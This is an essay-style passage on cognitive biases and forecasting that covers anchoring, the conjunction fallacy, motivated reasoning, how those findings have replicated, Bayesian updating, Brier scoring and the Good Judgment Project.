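At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, 115 forecasters, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probabilities of events in 1983. One group gave a complete suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations an average probability of 0.14%. Another group gave a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension an average of 0.47%. Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* (2007) notes that nobody in this experiment saw both statements, so the first group cannot have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". He concluded that extra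 detail makes a story more plausible even though it makes the story less probable, and he invited readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

### Anchors and narrow ranges

Another shortcut is to start from a number already at hand and adjust it. People usually adjust too little, so their answers stay close to the starting point, an error that Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. Those who saw 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and those who saw 65 gave 45%. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

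The starting point can also come from a person's own half-finished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median estimate was 2,250. The other group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median estimate was 512. The first few multiplications give a larger result in the descending version, and neither group adjusted upwards far enough to reach the correct answer, 40,320.

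Anchoring also helps to explain why plans fail. If a project has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, most people preferred a bet that required winning seven draws in a row, each with a 90% chance, to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on winning at least one of seven draws with a 10% chance each, although that bet has a 52% chance of success. In both cases their estimates stayed too close to the probability of one draw. The same error leads people to overestimate the chance that a project will succeed when every part must work, and to underestimate the risk of a reactor failing when a fault in any one part could cause it.

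Overconfidence may have a similar cause. In several studies, people gave a range for an unknown quantity, such as a future stock index, that they were 98% sure contained the true value. If they were well calibrated, meaning they were right as often as they expected to be, about 2% of the true values would have fallen outside their ranges. In most studies, about 30% did. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from their best guess and adjust too little in either direction, which makes the range too narrow.

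They tested this explanation by changing the starting point. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named a limit that they thought the true value had only a 10% chance of passing. The true values passed these limits 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median limits and gave the odds against the true value passing them. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median answer was only 3 to 1. This second group was too cautious, since events to which they gave an average probability of 34% happened 26% of the time. How overconfident people seem therefore depends partly on how one asks the question.

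### Why experience does not remove the errors

People encounter samples and averages all the time, but few discover the rules that govern them. Tversky and Kahneman described experienced flight instructors who had noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise does harm.

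The instructors' observations were accurate, but an exceptional landing is partly luck, so the next one will usually be closer to the trainee's average whatever the instructor says. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. Since people tend to praise good performances and criticise bad ones, they will keep concluding from ordinary experience that criticism works better than it does.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people fail to learn such rules because they do not sort their experiences in a useful way. A person would have to group their predictions by confidence and keep a tally to find out, for example, that only half of the ones they were 90% sure of came true, and hardly anyone does this naturally.

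Scientists make these mistakes too when they rely on intuition. Tversky and Kahneman had found in an earlier study that research psychologists expected even small samples to resemble the population closely. As a result, the psychologists ran studies with too few participants and greatly overestimated how often the results would replicate.

### How the findings have held up

Some of these findings survived the replication crisis better than others. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, put the success rate of the large replication projects in social psychology at about 30 to 50%, with effects roughly half the original size. In their own set of 28 classic findings from social psychology and the study of judgement, 16 (57%) replicated. People who bet on the outcomes beforehand had expected 70%.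 Tversky and Kahneman's work on small samples would predict such optimism, although with only 28 studies the gap could be due to chance.

An overall rate for such a mixed set is weak evidence about any particular bias. Anchoring has replicated very well. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein et al., 2014), known as the Many Labs project, repeated tests of 13 effects with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. In the four anchoring tests, participants estimated quantities such as the distance from San Francisco to New York after seeing a figure that was far too high or too low. All four succeeded, with larger effects than in the original study.

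Anchoring has replicated when people consciously consider the number, but subliminal anchoring, in which they see the number too briefly to notice it, has not. FORRT's *Studies published in the 2020s*, part of a catalogue of replications, lists two large, close replications of subliminal anchoring that Röseler and colleagues reported in 2021, both of which failed.

The conjunction fallacy has held up, but with more qualifications. In the preregistered study *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues asked 1,032 people to estimate how many of "100 people like Linda" fit a description, with different participants given different descriptions. The average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers but 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". Some critics had argued that people take "and" to include anyone in either group.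 But "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to read that way, produced almost the same average, 19.6.

The same participants read about James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18.4 in a hundred such people were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. They correctly gave the combination the lower estimate, even though James resembles an artist much more than a Republican and the representativeness heuristic would predict the same error as with Linda. The fallacy is real, but it depends more on the particular description than its fame suggests.

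The error rate also depends on the setting. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, found that fewer people got the Linda problem wrong when a correct answer earned them a small sum, and fewer still when they could talk it over with others. This fits the lower error rate that Tversky and Kahneman found for bets, and means that the 85% figure is a poor estimate of how often people make this mistake when something depends on the answer.

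Researchers have also found base-rate neglect outside written puzzles. In *Base-rate neglect based on base-rates in experience-based contingency learning*, participants learned the frequencies from a series of trials rather than from a description, and still gave the base rates too little weight. To study overconfidence, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,000 stock market forecasts from senior financial executives over ten years. They reported in 2013 that market returns fell within the ranges the executives were 80% confident in only 36% of the time.

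Priming, which relies on slight cues, has fared much worse. The Many Labs project tested two priming effects alongside anchoring, and neither priming effect replicated. A glimpse of the American flag was supposed to make people more conservative, and a picture of money was supposed to make them more favourable to the existing social order.

Kahneman had relied on priming research in his popular book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Replication Index, a psychology blog, scored each chapter on how likely its findings were to replicate. The chapter on priming scored lowest, at 19. A score below 50 implies that a result has a less than even chance of replicating. Kahneman replied that he had put too much faith in studies with too few participants, the error he and Tversky had described in other researchers decades earlier.

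The difference between anchoring and priming was partly visible in the original results. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues cite data from earlier replication projects, in which 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, but only 28% of those that had just met the usual threshold of 0.05. Luck or selective reporting can produce small differences between small groups much more easily than an error that 85% of a class makes.

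Rationalist writers drew on both kinds of research. Besides priming, a doubtful case is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a flying-saucer group whose members supposedly became more fervent after the world failed to end. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* tried to explain why cults come back stronger after such failures. Kelly's *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* (2025) uses newly opened archives to argue that the group broke up and stopped recruiting. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, now includes Kelly's paper in the reading list *‘cognitive bias’ directory*.

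## When more information fails to correct a belief

Most of the errors that Tversky and Kahneman recorded were on questions in which nobody had a stake. But people care whether the death penalty prevents murders, or whether their party is right about guns. On such questions, rationalists expect that facts will often fail to correct people, just as the textbook on government would have failed to correct Yudkowsky's Plato. Some psychologists have gone further and argued that unwelcome facts make people more certain of their errors, or that the most capable reasoners are the hardest to correct. Those stronger claims have held up poorly in later research, though they looked well supported when Yudkowsky was writing.

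### Unequal scrutiny

In motivated reasoning, the wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how a person seeks and weighs evidence. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not one wants it to be true. A hypochondriac who takes every ache as a symptom shows confirmation bias about a conclusion he dreads. In politics the two usually go together, because people mostly want their existing opinions to be right.

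Both can happen when people scrutinize evidence unequally. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, wrote that people with strong opinions are apt to accept confirming evidence "at face value" while examining disconfirming evidence critically. Even if all their criticisms are correct, they can still reach a badly wrong conclusion because they didn't examine the confirming evidence as critically.

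Suppose that ten studies address a question, five on each side, and that each has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of its own conclusion. Together they cancel out. Suppose also that three of the five studies on each side have a serious flaw, which a careful reader would find. Someone who checks all ten will discard three from each side and be left with two against two, which is still even odds. Someone who checks only the unwelcome studies will discard three of those and keep all five welcome ones, and so arrive at

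2⁵ ÷ 2² = 2³, or 8 to 1,

in favour of the conclusion they hoped for. Another ten studies of the same kind would take them to 64 to 1. This reader resembles the listener who hears about the heads and never the tails, except that here nobody else did the filtering.

### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states and the other compared crime rates before and after a change in the law. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so that neither side always had the better study. The students first saw a card with only the result, then a longer account with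 criticisms and replies. They rated how convincing each study was and how far their own views had moved, on scales from −8 to 8.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got much the same pattern.

| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
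| How convincing was the study that found deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing was the study that found none? | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Reported change in attitude after both (positive means towards the death penalty) | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.6 | −3.1 |

Everyone read the same mixed evidence, yet each side reported becoming more convinced of its original view. Psychologists call this attitude polarisation.

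In the 1979 experiment, students on both sides moved in the same direction after seeing only the result cards. The card against deterrence made supporters of the death penalty 0.7 points less favourable to it and opponents 0.9 points less. But after reading the details and criticisms of the study on that card, supporters reported that they had become 0.7 points more favourable. They seem to have found reasons in the longer account to reject a result that had briefly moved them.

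Guess and Coppock accept these numbers but not the conclusion that Lord and colleagues drew from them. All 48 students saw evidence on both sides, so there was no comparison group that saw different evidence. The students were also asked to estimate how much their views had changed, and some may have reported a large shift simply to express strong support for the death penalty. Several teams have since repeated the experiment and compared the positions people stated before and after. According to Guess and Coppock, none found polarisation by that measure.

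Earlier researchers had already narrowed the claim. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found in four studies that people were substantially biased in how they assessed essays on controversial topics, and that the changes they reported in their views on capital punishment were polarised. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) distinguished people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who start with no position and adopt a moderate one. Only the first group has really polarised, and Kuhn and Lao found that this happens, but infrequently.

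The ratings in the first two rows of the table have held up much better. People do judge a study partly by whether they like its result, but they can think poorly of a study and still move some way towards its conclusion.

### How often facts backfire

To find out whether people do move, Guess and Coppock ran three experiments in which chance decided what evidence each person saw.

The first experiment began about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando in June 2016, with a representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some saw a chart, from an invented study, in which states with stricter gun laws had fewer gun deaths and assaults. Others saw a chart showing the reverse, or no chart. Most of the effects were close to zero. In the clearest exception, the chart against gun laws reduced support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had favoured them, although their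 support should have grown if unwelcome evidence hardens opinion.

In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Those who had wanted a high minimum wage named a figure $1.70 lower after two videos against raising it than after one on each side. Those who had wanted a low one named a figure about $0.60 higher after two videos in favour of raising it, although that estimate is less certain.

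The third experiment reused the death-penalty materials from 1979 with 686 people, by the corrected count in Guess and Coppock's *Errata*, and varied the mixture of reports. People who read two reports that the death penalty deters murder believed in deterrence more than those who read two reports against it, by about one point on a seven-point scale. The difference was almost identical among supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Their attitudes to the punishment itself moved less, by about 0.7 points for supporters and 0.2 for opponents. This smaller shift need not be a bias, because someone who thinks executions are wrong can accept that they deter murder and still oppose them.

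Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock admit that a few individuals could have moved the other way without this being visible in the averages. But if backfiring were common among people whose views the evidence contradicts, it should have shown up in the averages for those groups.

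The best-known reports of backfiring came from Nyhan and Reifler, who found in 2010 that some readers believed a false claim more strongly after a news article corrected it. One claim was about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Wood and Porter later tried 36 versions of the experiment on different issues and found a backfire in one. Corrections about vaccines, however, have backfired more than once. Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2014 that correcting a vaccine myth made people who were already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate, and Nyhan and Reifler found the same in 2015. Corrections can therefore backfire, but withholding one for fear of making things worse is usually a mistake.

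### Knowledge as ammunition

Taber and Lodge's *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006) had the greatest influence on how rationalists think about why more information can fail to correct a belief. They had students choose and assess arguments about gun control and affirmative action, and reported that the results supported six predictions. Yudkowsky listed these predictions the following year in *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*.

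People with strong feelings rated arguments for their own side more highly, even when experimenters encouraged them to be objective. They spent more time and effort attacking the other side's arguments than examining their own side's. When they could choose their sources, they chose ones that agreed with them. Their views grew more extreme after a balanced set of arguments. These effects were stronger in people with the strongest attitudes and in those who knew the most about politics, because they had more "ammunition" to argue against unwelcome facts.

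The finding that views grew more extreme is hard to reconcile with what Guess and Coppock found. Yudkowsky worried about the finding on knowledge. Ideal Bayesians never expect to be worse off for learning something, since they can ignore a fact that turns out to be useless. Yudkowsky thought that learning more can leave people who are already biased worse off, and that facts about bias are especially dangerous to them.

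Yudkowsky takes the essay's examples from his own life. He once told his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time, then hastily added that she must apply this to herself as much as to others. She answered that it was great and that she was going to use it all the time. An acquaintance learned that experts are overconfident, concluded that nobody could trust them, and then offered a long, shaky extrapolation of his own. Another, whom Yudkowsky had told about clever people who argue themselves into error, waited until Yudkowsky said something he didn't like and accused him of being one of them, without pointing to any flaw in what Yudkowsky had said.

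Yudkowsky calls this last move a "Fully General Counterargument", an objection that a person can raise against any claim. If someone can make the accusation as easily when the claim is true as when it is false, its likelihood ratio is 1, and it should not change anyone's odds. When LessWrong later reran the essay, one reader wrote that he could always think of a few plausible biases when someone disagreed with him, but struggled to imagine misusing mathematics in the same way.

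Because of this warning, Yudkowsky resolved not to mention overconfidence to an audience until he had explained how people use such knowledge selectively. He spent half an hour of one lecture on that theme alone.

This evidence is thin, though. Three acquaintances are an anecdote, and Taber and Lodge measured knowledge of politics, not of cognitive biases. People who follow politics closely also tend to care more about it, so it is hard to tell whether knowledge or commitment explains the result. A better test would measure a skill unrelated to politics and check whether people with more of it reach more accurate or more partisan conclusions.

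### Reading a table about guns

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, ran that test with numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. They asked 1,111 American adults to read a small table of results from an imaginary experiment. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives a version about a ban on guns:

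| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The figures support the ban, because crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with the ban than of the cities without it. Participants in this kind of experiment do not get the last column. At a glance the ban looks harmful, because among the cities that had it, those where crime rose far outnumber those where it fell. They also outnumber the cities without the ban where crime rose, but this is because more cities had the ban.

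Some participants in Kahan's experiment saw a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Others saw the same numbers in a table about a cream for skin rashes. The researchers could also swap the column headings, so that identical figures supported the opposite answer.

Of all participants, 59% got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate participants did better, and 75% of the top tenth in numeracy were right. In the gun version, only 57% of the top tenth were right, and the result depended on which answer their politics favoured. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points.

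Kahan and colleagues attribute this to when people stop thinking. If a partisan likes the answer she sees at first glance, she accepts it. If she dislikes it, she looks harder, which helps only if she can work out the proportions. Their model's estimates fit that account. High numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 21 points for conservatives and 32 points for liberals when the correct answer suited them. When it did not suit them, the gains were 3 and 11 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

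If this finding is right, teaching people to reason better would drive them further apart. The finding became famous, but the statistical evidence for it was weak from the start. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so it could have been as small as 4.

Other teams tried to reproduce it. By one count, a single independent team succeeded, three had mixed results and six failed. The successful study was *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), which used Australian participants and data on climate change. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration and found that people read the numbers in line with their politics, but that highly numerate people were no more polarised than the rest.

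A guest post that the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) published on Kahan's blog questioned whether one of the failed replications was a convincing replication, and Kahan and Peters argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers could not settle the matter. To meet that objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a high-quality national panel, after confirming with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. They kept the original numbers in the table and added four more topics, including health care and taxes.

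Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numeracy helped them by practically the same amount whether or not the answer did. On gun control, the original topic, politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half, although the contrast between the two figures could be due to chance.

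This study is better than the original because it had twice as many participants and the researchers fixed their analysis in advance, so its findings should replace the earlier ones. Being good with numbers makes people more accurate, whether or not the correct answer suits their politics, and does not make them more effective partisans.

The 9.3-point effect is still a bias, and Stagnaro and colleagues tested one innocent explanation for it. A person with good reason to think that gun laws work might reasonably suspect that they have misread a table that seems to show otherwise. When the researchers controlled for what each person already believed about the policy, the effect of political identity fell only to 8.1 points. Ambiguity seems to increase the bias. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023) reported in *Motivated Numeracy* that the bias dropped significantly when they gave people a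 simplified version of the numerical problem.

### Feeling objective

People could correct for reading a table in a partisan way if they knew they were doing it. There is fairly strong evidence that they do not know, which supports Hanson's complaint that people feel they have already dealt with their biases.

Bensinger describes an experiment that Hansen and colleagues published in 2014 as *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies*. Participants predicted that learning a painting was by a famous artist would make it harder to judge the painting neutrally. Those who learned the artists' names did show the bias, compared with a control group, yet afterwards they said that their own judgements had been objective. They knew about the bias and had expected it to affect them, but this did not change how their judgements felt to them afterwards.

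In another study that Bensinger cites, participants considered a man and a woman for the post of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and participants thought whichever quality the man had was more important for the job. The participants who felt most objective showed the most bias. Introspection would not have helped them, because each had a respectable reason for the preference and it didn't feel like prejudice.

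The bias blind spot is the tendency to see biases in other people more readily than in oneself. In a survey of 76 people waiting in airports, respondents on average rated themselves much less susceptible to cognitive biases than the typical person there, which cannot be true of the group as a whole. Bensinger writes that the blind spot is especially severe in unusually intelligent and open-minded people.

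That overstates what West, Meserve and Stanovich found in the 2012 study usually cited for it. They asked students how prone they and others were to classic errors from the heuristics and biases literature, and counted it as a blind spot when students rated themselves less prone than others. More able students had a blind spot at least as large as everyone else's and, if anything, larger. Students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors, which counts against the possibility that able students who claimed to be less biased than average were simply correct. The safe conclusions are that intelligence does not protect against the blind spot and that admitting to one's biases does not, on its own, reduce them.

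### How much is ignorance and how much is bias

Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*, reports a meta-analysis by the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz of attempts to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, covering 56 samples and 27,996 participants. The attempts worked on average, with a small effect size of 0.16, although these beliefs ought to be the hardest to correct with facts because a believer can treat any contrary evidence as part of the plot. Checking a theory's specific claims, including its dates and figures, tended to work better than ridicule or teaching general rules of scepticism. Offering another explanation of the events also helped. A few attempts seemed to strengthen the beliefs. Many of the studies had too few participants, and most measured beliefs only immediately afterwards.

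*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports a more encouraging trial. More than 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. They then discussed it with an AI model that was instructed to argue against it and could answer their particular reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many of these people had presumably never heard a detailed reply to their own evidence, and to that extent they had lacked information. Even so, participants on average kept most of their belief in the theory after the conversation.

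The experiments with tables allow a rough comparison of two causes of error, the difficulty of the problem and partisanship. In Kahan's sample, fewer than half of even the more numerate participants correctly read the table about skin cream, which is not a political topic. Partisanship lowered accuracy by about another nine points among Stagnaro's participants. Most of the wrong answers in these experiments therefore came from the difficulty of the problem, and a good course in statistics would reduce them more than an appeal to be fair-minded.

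In these studies, facts nearly always move people's existing beliefs in the right direction, even when people dislike the facts, but usually not very far. Some of that shortfall is bias, as the lopsided ratings of the death-penalty studies suggest. But some of it is reasonable, because one report or conversation should not outweigh everything else a person has heard. These experiments can't show how large a shift would have been correct.

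The experiments also had people read unwelcome evidence, which they seldom do outside a study. When Taber and Lodge let people choose what to read, people chose their own side's sources. A partisan who has never seen the best case against her view lacks information, possibly because of her own reading habits.

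## Correcting beliefs in small steps and keeping score

Nobody could say how far the people in the experiments on guns and wages should have changed their minds. Forecasts are easier to judge, because the event either happens or doesn't. Someone can state a probability, decide in advance what would raise or lower it, revise it in proportion to the evidence, and write down what happened. After many forecasts, they can check the record to see whether their probabilities were too high, too low or too extreme, and adjust. Rationalists who talk of becoming less wrong mostly mean something like this.

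### Admitting evidence against a belief

In *Update Yourself Incrementally* (2007), Yudkowsky complains that people argue as if a true theory could have no evidence against it and a false theory none in its favour. Anyone who thinks this way has to explain away every contrary fact, because admitting even one would mean giving up the theory. But a theory that a coin lands heads 95% of the time predicts about one tail in every twenty flips.

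Suppose the only alternative is that the coin is fair. Each head is 1.9 times as probable with the weighted coin (0.95 / 0.5), and each tail only 0.1 times as probable (0.05 / 0.5). A tail cuts the odds on the weighted coin to a tenth of what they were, and a believer should admit this. Four more heads will more than make up for it, since 1.9⁴ is about 13. After nineteen heads and one tail, the odds on the weighted coin are about 20,000 times what they were at the start. If the coin is fair, tails will keep coming up and the odds on the weighted coin will fall, even though no single flip refutes the belief.

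Yudkowsky expects readers to object that people who concede a point lose the debate. He answers that "rationality is not for winning debates" but for deciding which side to join. His title is slightly misleading because the right step is not always small. A tail moves the odds much further than a head does. Small steps are right when the evidence is weak, as most everyday evidence is.

### Why nobody can plan to be convinced

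In 1631 Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, published an account of how courts reasoned about them. Courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, reasoning that witches try to seem virtuous. Fear in prison showed guilt, and so did calm. Spee had heard enough cases to know both halves of each argument, but Yudkowsky, who retells this in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), points out that someone who attended a single trial would hear only one.

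The courts were breaking a rule of probability. For a claim H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E).

A person's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after looking at the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. Yudkowsky calls this conservation of expected evidence. It is also known as the law of total expectation, according to LessWrong's reference entry.

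Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely, and a test has an 80% chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The overall chance of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%. A positive result raises the belief to 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. A negative result lowers it to 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. The average is

0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%,

which is where the person started. If a good life raises the probability that a woman is a witch, a wicked life must lower it. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions before an experiment: once the result is in, it is easy to believe that either outcome would have supported the theory.

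A prediction's success and failure can change confidence in a theory by different amounts. Suppose a person is 95% sure of a theory, and a prediction has a 90% chance of coming true if the theory is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. The prediction will probably come true, which should raise the person's confidence by about 4 points, to 99%. If it fails, their confidence should drop by about 25 points, to 70%. People who are nearly certain should therefore expect their confidence to rise slightly most of the time and occasionally fall a lot.

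In an essay about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for a claim will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If someone gives a claim a 1% probability but sees a 60% chance of giving it 2% next year, their expected future probability is already at least 1.2%, so they should raise their estimate now. A LessWrong contributor applies this to research in *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, arguing that anyone who can foresee the conclusion of their reasoning should adopt it at once. People who mistake a prejudice for foresight could then skip the reading that might have corrected them.

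Evidence can make beliefs more accurate even when it leaves the average belief where it was. In the example of the test, a person guessing whether the claim is true will be right half the time without the test and 70% of the time with it, by guessing "true" after a positive result and "false" after a negative one. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a general theorem that a person who follows the standard rules can never expect to make worse decisions by learning something first.

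These calculations all use the person's own probabilities. A judge who believed that witches lead better lives than innocent women could follow the rule perfectly and still condemn the innocent. To catch that kind of error, someone has to compare beliefs with what happens.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast needs a probability before anyone can score it, because a statement like "There might be a coup" is consistent with either outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. The score penalizes confident errors heavily. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

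Suppose someone keeps saying 95% but is right only 75% of the time. Their expected score is

0.75 × 0.05² + 0.25 × 0.95² = 0.2275.

If they said 75% instead, it would be

0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875.

Their score has improved by 0.04 only because they stopped overstating their confidence, without learning anything new about the events. The improvement is the square of the 20-point gap between the confidence they claimed and how often they were right. Answering 75% gives them a better score than any other answer would. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe.

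A forecaster needs more than calibration to be useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also gives high probabilities to the days when it rains and low ones to the days when it doesn't. This skill is called discrimination, and it usually requires some knowledge of the weather.

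### Predictions and bets

Rationalists made a habit of this kind of record-keeping. For several years, Scott Alexander published a list of predictions with a probability for each, then graded them at the end of the year. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a calibration game that the grantmaker developed for its staff and released to the public.

A record of predictions has to be fairly long before it is informative. Someone who makes twenty predictions at 95% confidence should expect one to fail. If five fail, the forecaster is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person making unrelated predictions would have that many failures in only about one in 400 such sets. Two failures would be too few to show whether the forecaster is overconfident.

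Bets can also expose overconfidence. A person who claims to be 95% sure should be willing to risk $19 to win $1, and people often discover when offered such a bet that they are less sure than they said. A bet can also give both sides of a disagreement a reason to settle it. If Ann thinks an event is 80% likely and Ben thinks it is 40% likely, Ann can stake $60 against Ben's $40. Each then expects to gain $20 on average, based on their own estimate, though at most one of them can be right.

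The result of one bet is weak evidence about who judged better. If the event happens, a neutral observer should only double the odds that Ann's estimate was better, because she thought the event twice as probable as Ben did. People also refuse bets because they dislike gambling or cannot afford to lose, so a refusal does not prove that someone was bluffing. Many of the questions people argue about most, such as whether a policy was fair, never get an answer that both sides would accept.

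Prediction markets extend the idea to a crowd. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a shared estimate of the event's probability. Hanson was an early advocate of these markets, long before he started Overcoming Bias.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that people can improve at forecasting comes from a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. Five university-based groups competed to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012 or whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership. The Good Judgment Project, which included the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit the win to training, teams and markets that rewarded careful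 thinking, the selection of top forecasters, and better ways of combining forecasts.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments that the project ran inside the tournament. In the first year, the project randomly assigned volunteers to receive probability training or not, and to work alone or in a team. The training took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from a reference class (a set of similar past cases), to average estimates from different sources, and to guard against overconfidence, confirmation bias and base-rate neglect. Participants could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed.

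At the end of the year the researchers took the most accurate 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together. The table gives average scores from the second year for questions that stayed open at least a month. The project used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Second-year forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
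|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Early in the life of a question, untrained people working alone did little better than they would have by always saying 50%. Training helped them at every stage. Its effect within teams was less even, and it made no difference in the last week. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that, over all four years, people who had less than an hour of training scored 6 to 11% better than those who had none. That is a modest gain, but it took unusually little training and appeared in forecasts of real events over many months.

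The superforecasters did far better than everyone else, but they were not randomly assigned to their teams, so the table doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from talent and how much from working together. If they had simply been lucky, they would have slipped back towards the average in the second year, as the flight instructors' trainees did after an exceptional landing, but they did not. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) reports that intelligence tests taken beforehand consistently predicted accuracy over two tournament seasons.

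These volunteers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. They also had less reason than most partisans to want a particular answer, because few Americans have strong feelings about who will govern Zimbabwe. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about whether an hour of training would help someone read a table about gun control.

### Whether small steps make forecasts better

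Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, used the tournament to test whether good forecasters revise their beliefs in small steps. The study covered 515 people, who worked alone, and 481 questions. They measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, so that the same forecasts weren't used to measure both.

The typical forecaster made an initial estimate and one revision, and the average revision was 20 percentage points. People who revised more often were more accurate, as were people who made smaller revisions. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and revised them by 11 points at a time. Re-entering the same estimate was associated with slightly lower accuracy.

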